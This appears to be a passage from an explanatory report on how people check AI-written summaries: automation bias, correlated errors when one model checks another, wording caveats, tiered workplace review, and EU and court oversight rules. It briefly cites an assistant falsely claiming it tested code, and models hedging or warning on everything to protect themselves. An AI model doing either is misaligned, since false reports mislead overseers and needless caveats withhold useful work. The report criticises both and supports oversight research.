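When an answer drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to the animal, people seemed to judge it somewhat better with the full article than with the passages, although the difference could be due to chance. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the support, so the catch rates apply to people who used it.

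*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, also found that evidence works better than a verdict. People judged whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate, and some had help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% unaided. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% unaided, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, they did worse than they would have alone.

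After more practice, people's unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped. Seeing the full output with its confidence score now made them less accurate. Someone who checks the same kind of claim every day may do best without AI help.

In a fact-checking study in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied less on the AI used the evidence more, while those who relied on it more used its explanations more. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that reading evidence makes people rely less on the AI.

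### Help that removes useful corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) shows that AI help can leave accuracy almost unchanged while making people worse at finding errors. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about the behaviour of AI systems, such as whether a plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. AI models answered the same questions. At least three people judged each question under each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

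People worked alone or with one of two AI assistants. One, based on Claude Sonnet, offered up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. The other, based on Gemini, divided the question into smaller ones and answered the ones it was confident about.

| | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Several possible answers (Sonnet)** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
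| **Smaller questions (Gemini)** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the models were right, people scored 7.3 percentage points higher with Sonnet's help and 11.5 higher with Gemini's. These gains hid losses on the questions the models got wrong. Sonnet got about 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. On those, people with its help gave about 56 fewer right answers than people without it, and on the other 653 they gave about 48 more. The net loss was only about eight right answers, but the 56 lost were the ones that could have corrected the model.

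Choosing from a list did not make people look critically at the alternatives. On a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they probably found the same wrong answer convincing independently.

Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons, not causal effects. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so differences between the participants may account for part of the gap. An earlier study of a similar method, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found no such loss. Seeing two candidate answers raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI got right and from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it got wrong, though the smaller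 gain could be chance. That study used only 122 questions, all of which the AI had answered with low confidence. In both studies, this kind of help did much more for people when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

This is another reason for the analyst to form her own view of a claim before she asks an assistant about it.

### Asking a second AI

Some business leaders already use one AI to check another. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by the research company GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

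A second AI helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of false claims that each AI accepts as true, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂)).

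Suppose one AI accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the first accepts 100. The table shows how many of those the second would catch.

| Correlation (ρ) | False claims both accept | Share of the first AI's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 5 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 21 | 79% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 50% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written verdicts of 15 openly available models. These models were much less accurate than those in the example. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims, and up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false. The tests used pairs of opposite claims, so half the claims were false, far more than in an ordinary summary. On the other hand, the models judged fixed claims, and their errors might overlap more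 when one model judges text another has written.

The common advice to pick a model from a different developer may help less than people expect. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way. The accuracy of each model mattered more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so better models may make fewer mistakes but be less useful for catching each other's.

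Asking the same AI again is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered difficult science questions 50 times each. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed.

Adding more AIs brings little new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. With an average error correlation of 0.391, the nine models were worth

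9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops, and the panel beat every individual judge even though its votes were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above their overall rate. That may be enough for the internal memo, but a one in eleven chance of error is too high for the client's.

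A second AI is most useful when it has something the first one lacked. If the assistant wrote from memory, the analyst can give another system the study and ask for the passage with the growth figure, without mentioning the assistant's answer. The second AI only finds the passage, and she checks the figure by reading it herself. A person's errors also tend to overlap less with an AI's than another AI's errors do. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between the two models.

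She can also put a claim and its opposite to an AI in separate conversations. If it accepts both, one answer must be wrong. But an AI that consistently accepts the false version and rejects the true one will pass this test. She therefore has good reason to open the source if the answers conflict, and only weak reason to skip it if they don't.

### A plan for a ten-claim summary

Suppose the analyst's summary of the forty-page study makes ten claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. There is then a 65% chance that at least one is wrong. Seven of the claims are simple, such as a figure or a date, and the other three combine several parts of the study.

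1. She reads the summary once, numbers the claims, and marks any contradictions (2 minutes).
2. She searches the study for each of the seven simple claims and compares the wording and the number (7 minutes).
3. She reads the relevant sections for the three combined claims (9 minutes).
4. She closes the summary, reads the study's methods and limitations, and notes what a client would need to know (5 minutes).

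The fourth step is for finding omissions that the other steps would not reveal, such as the missing remark about the single region. Reading the source with the summary closed makes it easier to notice what the assistant left out.

The whole plan takes 23 minutes, including 16 for steps 2 and 3, the comparison with the source. The next table compares these steps with two shortcuts. It is based on three assumptions: comparing a claim with its source catches 75% of errors, close to the rates in Irons and colleagues' experiment; an AI explanation catches 40%; and only a quarter of the wrong claims look suspicious.

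| Method | Time | Wrong claims found, per 100 summaries | Summaries still containing a wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two suspicious claims with the source | 3 minutes | 19 of 100 | 57% |
| Read an AI explanation of all ten | 4 minutes | 40 of 100 | 46% |
| Compare all ten with the source | 16 minutes | 75 of 100 | 22% |

Comparing every claim takes 12 minutes longer than reading AI explanations and finds 0.35 more errors per summary. The extra time is worth spending if missing an error would be worse than losing about 34 minutes (12 / 0.35). That is clearly true for the client's report, but probably not for Monday's private reading.

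The 75% comes from short articles, and errors may be harder to catch in a dense study. The analyst can measure her own catch rate by asking a colleague to alter a few claims in old summaries without saying which. The changes should be as plausible as an assistant's errors, or her measured rate will be too high.

If she has only five minutes, she should first check the claims that would do the most damage if wrong, whether or not they look suspicious. If she finds that the assistant misread one column of a table, she should check every figure from that table. At least two wrong claims among the first five would also be a warning about the rest, since that would happen only about 8% of the time if the error rate were 10%. She might then do better to write the summary herself.

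If she still can't confirm a claim, she can delete it or tell the client it is unconfirmed. A summary with nine confirmed claims is usually more useful to a client than a summary with ten, one of which may be false.

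## How an assistant should present imperfect work

The analyst could check her summary faster if the assistant told her which of its ten claims were doubtful. Suppose two of them each have a 30% chance of being wrong and the other eight a 5% chance, so each summary still has one error on average. If she compares only the two doubtful claims with the study, she spends about 3 minutes per summary and finds 45 errors per hundred summaries. When she chose two claims that looked suspicious to her, she spent the same time and found 19.

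An assistant may not know which of its claims are doubtful, although Steyvers and colleagues found useful information in models' internal confidence. It can more easily tell the user how it did the work, for example that it read only the abstract, wrote a figure from memory or never ran the code. The user has no other easy way to learn these things.

### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". The word "does" covers unfinished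 work. An assistant that says it tested a program when it only wrote it breaks this rule, even if the program runs.

An August update to OpenAI's Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the October version drops most of the detailed style rules and that, under its new section on human oversight, models should make errors and risks visible.

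In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published for its Claude models on 21 January 2026, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues judge a user's reliance by whether she would endorse it on reflection. The analyst would probably endorse relying on the assistant for the gist of a study, but she would not endorse relying on it for a client's growth figure if she learned that it had written the figure from memory.

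The two standards therefore depend on each other. Anthropic's is based on what the user would think of her reliance if she considered it properly, and she can do that only if the assistant is honest about its work, as OpenAI requires.

Neither company wants a warning on everything. Askell and colleagues reject help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". They worry that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation may learn to protect itself instead of meeting the person's needs. Companies can also want to protect themselves. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and a blanket warning may serve that goal without helping the user.

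Both documents leave much to the model's judgement. Askell and colleagues generally prefer this to strict rules, which fail in situations nobody foresaw, but they accept that it makes behaviour less predictable. The analyst therefore can't tell from the absence of a warning whether the assistant checked a figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. In a typical difficult case, the assistant has an answer that is probably right, and the user is in a hurry and hasn't said what the answer is for.

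Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these rules. KIberblick reports that OpenAI says its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so users cannot assume that an assistant will disclose poor work.

### Putting doubt into words

In its design guidance, Microsoft suggests that assistants express doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". The guidance cites a 2024 experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. They could look up anything, and most also saw answers from an AI, which was wrong on four of the questions. In two groups, half of the AI's answers included expressions of doubt.

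| Group | Questions people got right | Final answers that matched the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 58.4% |
| AI without doubts | 63.9% | 80.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| AI with "It's unclear, but…" | 67.9% | 77.6% |

Doubts expressed in the first person raised accuracy by 9 points, while the gain from impersonal ones could be due to chance. Even the first-person wording only brought people's accuracy back to roughly that of people who had no AI.

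The researchers placed the doubts at random, so a doubtful answer was as likely to be right as a confident one. The doubts probably helped because they made people look elsewhere, which is useful when half the answers are wrong but might be harmful with a better assistant. When the AI was right, impersonal doubt lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and when it was wrong, the same doubt raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. Suppose an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time added impersonal doubt to every answer. Over 1,000 answers, this would prevent about 8 errors and cause about 111. By the same calculation, first-person doubt would prevent about 4 errors and cause about 29. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that an assistant should express doubt only where it has a reason to.

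Expressing doubt also had drawbacks for users. People who saw the first-person version rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubts. People in the impersonal group took about 23 seconds longer over an answer that expressed doubt than over a confident one.

The choice of words can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

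| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The shares move in steps of four points, which suggests only about 25 answers per phrase, so the smaller differences mean little. But people treated "I'm not sure" almost as a refusal, and it was also the most common expression of doubt the paper found in chat models' answers. An assistant that uses it for an answer with an 85% chance of being right may lead people to reject a good answer. In the medical experiment, however, people still went along with more than 70% of the doubtful answers. The same words seem able to produce very different behaviour, depending on what other information people have.

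Explaining why a result is uncertain is probably more useful than stating how uncertain it is. If the assistant writes "the study gives two growth figures, and I used the one for 2024", the analyst knows which page to open and what to look for. "I am 60% confident" helps only if the assistant is right about 60% of the time when it writes that, and it doesn't show her where the problem is.

### Marking likely errors and omissions

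An assistant can also mark doubtful passages in the text. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a test of this by researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's business researchers had 70 hours to write two short company profiles. They received drafts from ChatGPT and could consult any source.

One group got plain drafts. Another got drafts with likely errors marked in orange, followed by a list of points from the prompt that the draft had left out. The last group also saw purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and other sources of information.

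| | Plain draft | Errors and omissions marked | Matching text marked as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions people detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first profile | – | No reliable difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second profile | – | No reliable difference | 61% |

People with plain drafts also missed 31% more errors than the other groups in the first profile and 10% more in the second. The article gives only these relative differences, so they could represent a few errors or many.

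The result for omissions is more impressive because training people about omission errors had no effect in Skitka's experiment. A list of missing points gives the reader something to look at, but it could include only what the prompt had mentioned. If the analyst never asked which regions the study covered, the list wouldn't remind her to.

Marking text that seemed correct made the work much slower and brought no visible benefit. An assistant would do better to mark only errors and omissions. Marking these did not measurably change people's trust in such tools or their willingness to use them, so it apparently did little to reduce their satisfaction.

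However, the highlighting was unusually good because people had done part of it by hand. A working tool would highlight some correct passages and miss some errors, and readers might then assume unmarked text is correct. The researchers planted some unmarked errors to study what people notice, but the article doesn't report separately how many of those each group caught. Participants also stayed close to the drafts, with finished profiles 60% to 80% similar to ChatGPT's text.

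### Making the user decide first

A stricter design holds back the assistant's answer until the user has given their own. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that force people to think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

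That research dealt with choices between a few options. Deciding first is harder when the output is a two-page draft, because the user would have to write much of it herself. Ghosh and colleagues tested a milder approach with 214 people and five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft from GPT-4o and rated whether the work was ready to use. Three of the five outputs contained planted errors. Some participants then answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. Finally, everyone reviewed the draft.

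People who had considered the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who had considered a changed step accepted the most. These two groups differed reliably, but no group did reliably better or worse than the people who had answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for the tasks and participants' habits of thought, the questions about assumptions were associated with about 0.45 times the odds of an accurate review. The paper's abstract says these questions reduced over-reliance most effectively, which is more than the results support.

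Participants rated the questions about a changed step as more helpful, although the group that received them accepted more faulty drafts than any other. A developer who chose between the two designs by user preference would have picked the worse one. Reported workload didn't differ measurably between the groups, so the questions didn't seem to make the tasks feel harder.

Since participants had already seen the draft, this experiment doesn't show whether deciding first would help with generated text. For a quick version, the assistant might ask the analyst which points she expects the summary to cover, then show where the summary differs. That could reveal an omission, such as the missing region, if she thought to mention it. Answering would take her a minute or two, which is reasonable for the client's report but would soon annoy her if the assistant asked with every request.

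### When a caveat is worth reading

A warning on every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check. In Skitka's flight simulation, the word "Verify" on the screen did not reduce errors, and Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked general statements that AI can make mistakes. But without any warnings, users have to guess which parts the assistant was unsure of, which they do poorly.

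Caveats are harder to use well when an assistant is more accurate. Suppose an assistant attaches a caveat to 60% of its wrong claims and 10% of its right ones. If 10% of its claims are wrong, 1,000 claims produce 150 caveats, of which 60 are justified. If only 1% are wrong, they still produce 105 caveats, but just 6 are justified. Parasuraman and Riley found that operators neglect alarms that are false this often. As the assistant improves, it has to become more selective about its caveats, or users will learn to skip them.

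Under the checking rule, a caveat is useful if it leads the user to a check worth making. Whether a check is worth making depends on the stakes as well as on the doubt. In the ten-claim summary, comparing one claim with the study takes about 1.6 minutes and catches 75% of errors. This is worthwhile if an undetected error would waste more than about 7 minutes for the doubtful claims, which have a 30% chance of error, or more than about 43 minutes for the others, which have a 5% chance.

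The assistant's note on the same summary should therefore depend on the consequences of an error. If an error would waste five minutes of the analyst's time, the assistant can leave out the caveats. If it would waste 20, the assistant should point out only the two doubtful claims. For the client's report, she should check everything, and the note mainly helps her decide where to start. The note could do harm if it led her to skip the other eight claims, because she would then find 45 errors per hundred summaries instead of 75.

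An assistant can reduce this danger by saying what it checked as well as what it doubts. "I compared the seven figures with the study but not the three conclusions" takes a few seconds to read and shows the analyst which unmarked claims the assistant checked. The statement has to be true, and she should occasionally test it by reading the study herself.

The position of a caveat also matters. If the assistant puts it only in the chat, an analyst who copies a summary into a report will leave the caveat behind. When the doubt is serious, the assistant can put a note in brackets next to the figure itself, so that the analyst has to deal with it before she sends the report, even if she has forgotten the conversation by then.

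### Asking about the use, and declining to guess

An assistant has to know or infer the stakes of a task to adjust its care to them. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's October update added guidance on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Context is often enough to infer the stakes. For example, a request for a leaflet that mentions a clinic needs more care than a request for a birthday poem.

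Context can also mislead an assistant. If it remembers that a user is a nurse, it may treat her quiz questions as requests for medical advice, or assume that she will spot a wrong dose in a field she doesn't work in. The assistant should ask what the output is for when the likely uses would require different work and it can't tell which one the user has in mind. Otherwise, the question wastes the user's time.

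When the difference is small, the assistant can answer at once and state its assumption. For example, it can say, "I wrote this for your own reading, so I haven't compared the figures with the tables." The analyst gets the work without having to answer a question first, and she can correct the assumption if the work is for a client.

Sometimes the assistant should not answer at all. Let q be the chance that its answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one. If the user will accept the answer unchecked, giving it is better than declining when

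q × b > (1 − q) × L,

which means that q must be greater than L / (L + b). When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains, the assistant should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, it should answer only if q is above 99%.

The net score on AA-Omniscience rewards answering whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so a model that followed this rule perfectly would guess far too often for medical work. But an assistant that never guesses withholds answers that would be good enough for low-stakes uses.

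Declining to answer matters more because users seldom do so themselves once they can get an answer from an AI, as the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues showed. If that AI had declined, more participants might have declined too. An assistant that declines can still help, for example by telling the user which document would contain the answer.

### One request for three uses

Suppose a user asks for a few lines about honey. The table shows how an assistant might respond once it knows what the lines are for.

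| Use | What the assistant writes | What it adds about its work |
|---|---|---|
| Party quiz | Which food can keep for years in a sealed jar? Honey. | Nothing |
| School handout | Bees make honey from nectar. It can keep for years in a sealed jar because it contains a lot of sugar and little water. | "I left out the story about edible honey in Egyptian tombs because I couldn't find a reliable source for it." |
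| Medical leaflet for parents | Do not give honey to a baby under 12 months old. It can cause infant botulism, a rare but serious illness. [Advice on honey for coughs in older children: a clinician to supply.] | "I haven't compared this with current national guidance. A clinician should approve the whole text before you print it." |

A mistake in the quiz might cause an argument, which the players can settle by looking up the answer on a phone. A false story is harder for a teacher to correct once thirty children have taken it home, so the assistant leaves out a claim it can't support and explains why. In the leaflet, it declines to write the advice on coughs, marks the gap in the text itself and states which check is missing.

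What counts as an omission also depends on the use. The quiz leaves out the warning about babies, and no player needs it. But if the user later copies the quiz answer into the leaflet, nothing in it will show that a warning is missing. The assistant could have prevented this by adding "written for a quiz, so it contains no safety advice". Hardly anyone turns a quiz into a leaflet, though, and an assistant that guarded against every such possibility would soon be putting a caveat on everything again.

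## Setting rules for a workplace and testing whether they work

A note from the assistant helps only the person who reads it. A firm whose staff use assistants all day also has to decide which outputs somebody must check and who is responsible for them. Then it has to test whether the checks catch errors.

### Why "always check" fails

The simplest rule is that staff must check everything. Suppose the analyst's firm uses an AI assistant for 1,000 memos a year, of which 900 are internal and 100 go to clients. The error rate, losses and $40 cost of each check are the same as in the earlier memo example.

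| Policy | Cost of checks | Average loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| Check everything | $40,000 | $13,600 | $53,600 |
| Check 30% of each kind | $12,000 | $27,880 | $39,880 |
| Check only client memos | $4,000 | $19,000 | $23,000 |

With this mix of memos, a rule to check everything costs the firm more than no checks, even if everyone obeys it. If staff have time for only 300 checks, the rule gives them no reason to start with the client memos. They may spread their checks evenly, as in the third row, and 70 client memos would then go out unchecked.

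The rule is also hard to enforce, because a checked memo looks the same as an unchecked one. The person who skips a check saves time, while the firm or the client bears most of the loss from any resulting error. A manager usually finds out about the skipped check only after an error causes trouble, when the rule is mostly useful for identifying who broke it.

### Sorting uses by stakes

A better rule requires more checking where an error would do more harm. An office might use three levels:

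| Level | Examples | Required check | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: an error wastes a little time and is easy to undo | Private summary, list of ideas, internal memo | None for each output; somebody fully checks a random sample every month | Nobody |
| Substantial: clients or other teams rely on the output | Client memo, budget figures, standard reply to customers | The author compares figures, quotations and citations with their sources and looks for omissions | The author |
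| Serious: an error could harm someone's health, rights or livelihood | Medical leaflet, court filing, shortlist of job applicants | The author's check, then a separate one by a second person who knows the subject and has the sources | The second person, who can block release |

The level depends on what the output is for, so a reply to one customer moves up a level when the firm makes it a template. With the memo figures, the boundary between the low and substantial levels is a loss of about $1,333. The firm can turn this into examples so that nobody has to calculate it. The serious level should apply regardless of the arithmetic, because the people at risk haven't agreed to bear the loss.

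Staff will sometimes assign an output too low a level to save time. The firm can reduce this by using the higher level in doubtful cases and by including some low-level outputs in the monthly sample to see whether they were assigned correctly. The person who signs should add a short record of the check, such as "all figures compared with the study, regions added".

### How unchecked use spreads

People also learn from their colleagues which checks they can skip. Biswas models checking with 400 simulated users, who each work alone on 100 tasks. On each task, the user accepts the AI's answer or checks it, then updates her opinion of the AI. Checking shows her how good the answer was, while accepting it leaves her with a vaguer and more favorable impression, so a user who stops checking learns less about the AI's errors.

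In one version of the model, users can also see what their colleagues do. The value a user places on accepting an answer unchecked is then

expected quality of the answer − effort + s × π.

Here π is the share of the colleagues a user can see who accepted their last answer unchecked, with influential colleagues counting for more, and s is the strength of their example. The more the user values one option over another, the higher the odds that she chooses it.

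Suppose a user values checking and accepting equally, so that, leaving aside the option of working alone, she checks half the time. If 80% of her colleagues accept answers unchecked and s is 0.3, accepting gains 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 in value. With Biswas's settings, the odds of accepting become e^(10 × 0.24), or about 11 to 1, so she now checks only about 8% of the time, even though the AI has not improved. Her colleagues see this, and some of them check less too.

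Biswas tested this feedback in four arrangements, which differed in who could see whom and how they counted repeated information. In all four, the average over-reliance score rose from 0.30 or 0.31 without the feedback to about 0.51 with it. In a direct comparison, the share of tasks that users checked fell from 29% to 0.4%.

Average over-reliance stayed the same when users only shared their experiences of the AI's quality, although their opinions became more alike. Influential users affected average over-reliance when they passed on their opinions instead of their experiences. If the best-connected users started out least trusting, over-reliance fell slightly, from 0.299 to 0.272. The decline in checking was gradual, which would make it harder for a manager to notice.

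Biswas then tried three remedies, using hard tasks and a poor AI. Regret is the value that users lose compared with the best choice.

| Change | Tasks checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None: unchecked use is visible | 4% | 0.22 |
| Make checking visible too | 100% | 0.07 |
| Weaken the influence of visible unchecked use by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Make checking cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking visible cut over-reliance from 0.49 to zero. Weakening the influence of unchecked use cut it to 0.39. Making checking easier had the least effect, because users still copied colleagues who didn't check.

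These results all come from a simulation that Biswas did not fit to data from any workplace. The ranking of the remedies depends partly on how strong Biswas made them. Colleagues who checked influenced others more than three times as strongly as colleagues who didn't, and weaker settings restored only some of the checking. In a separate analysis of hard tasks with a poor AI, the effort of checking affected over-reliance more than any other factor. Easier checks also helped a great deal in the maze experiments with real people.

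Biswas presents the results as hypotheses for field experiments. A firm could run a small experiment by having some teams attach their record of checks to shared documents while others work as before, then comparing how many errors each group misses. Counting the records would not be enough, because people can write "figures compared" without comparing them, which never happened in the simulation.

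### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that develop these systems, called providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing them must be able to override the output and to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

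For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

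None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

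Most everyday use, such as summarising a study or drafting a market memo, will remain outside Article 14 even then, because it is not on the high-risk list. VDE, a German technology association, quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". But a system can still fall under the rules when people use it through a familiar chat window. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers general questions from employees with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. It advises firms to write down why they consider a system high-risk or not.

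A broader duty already applies to ordinary office use. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills to make informed decisions about AI. They previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the July regulation softened that duty. Enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

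Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it, since Skitka's training did not reduce omission errors. This matters in recruitment, where some systems extract information from CVs, score the applicants and produce a shortlist, leaving the final decision to a recruiter (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). A recruiter who reads only the shortlist can reject a weak candidate but can't notice a strong one the system left out. To find such errors, she would have to read some of the rejected applications too.

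### What courts require of people who sign

Court rules on citations bind more people today. The rule in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) took effect on 15 June. Anyone who signs a document filed in Florida's state courts represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If they don't exist or are inaccurately cited, the court can give the signer a chance to respond and then reprimand them, order them to pay costs, strike the document or dismiss the case.

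The rule covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. This matters because about 60% of the 1,058 American cases recorded in Charlotin's database by June 2026 involved people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library.

Several local courts in Florida had required people to disclose their use of AI. Florida's Supreme Court replaced those orders with one statewide rule about citations that doesn't mention AI. Nobody has to decide whether a spelling checker or a search summary counts as AI, and a lawyer who copies a false citation from a colleague is responsible for it too.

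Signers must also have read the document and believe there are good grounds for it. But the new wording doesn't expressly mention quotations, and false quotations from real cases were a large part of the problem with Renfer's brief. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports a more explicit rule at the 10th Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, where from the start of 2027 lawyers and people without lawyers must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite.

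It is too early to tell whether such rules reduce errors. Charlotin's count of new cases was already falling before Florida's rule took effect, so a further fall would not show that the rule had worked.

### When a signature only shifts the blame

One objection to rules like these is that human review can become a formality. The firm has a reviewer sign off on work without giving her a real chance of finding the error, then blames her when something goes wrong. Suppose she has two hours to approve 40 summaries, or three minutes for each. Comparing ten claims with their source takes about 16 minutes. Clients will take her signature to mean that somebody checked the work, though hardly anyone could do that in three minutes.

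Some evidence supports this worry. Most of the doctors in the simulation of patient messages missed the errors they were supposed to catch, and IAPP writes that firms often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. The penalties can also fall on the wrong person. The 10th Circuit will be able to dismiss an appeal over a false citation, which punishes a client who may never have seen the brief.

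These are reasons to give reviewers what they need or, if the firm won't, to stop calling the review a safeguard. A reviewer needs the sources, enough time, knowledge of the subject, and the power to hold the work back. Article 26 will require much of this for high-risk systems. Removing the overworked reviewer's signature would still leave the summaries unchecked, but it would at least stop giving clients false assurance.

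The firm should also record its own part in the decision, including how much time it allowed for each review and whether a manager set the three-minute limit. American companies have a further reason to keep such records. In a memo of 3 December 2026, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show the human instructions, decisions and warnings around its use of AI (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). The memo creates no new legal duty.

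Better working conditions are not enough if reviewers lack information about how the system works. Punzi and colleagues warn that a firm that builds a recruitment system on another company's general-purpose model may not get the technical information it needs, which can make the system hard for the employer to oversee. A reviewer with plenty of time may still be unable to tell why one applicant scored higher than another.

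### Planting errors to test the checks

A firm can find out whether its reviews are a formality by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Researchers use the same method in experiments. In an office, it might work like this:

1. Somebody outside the team takes copies of past outputs and checks them thoroughly until they are known to be right.
2. She alters some of them, using the kinds of mistakes the assistant makes, such as a figure from the wrong row or a missing condition. She leaves the others as they are.
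3. She mixes both kinds into the team's ordinary work and keeps a list of them.
4. The reviewers handle them as usual, and she counts how many altered outputs they catch and how many sound ones they reject.
5. She removes every test document before it can reach a client or an official file.

Staff should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when. The planted errors should also be rare. If one appears in every third document, reviewers will be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how many errors they normally catch.

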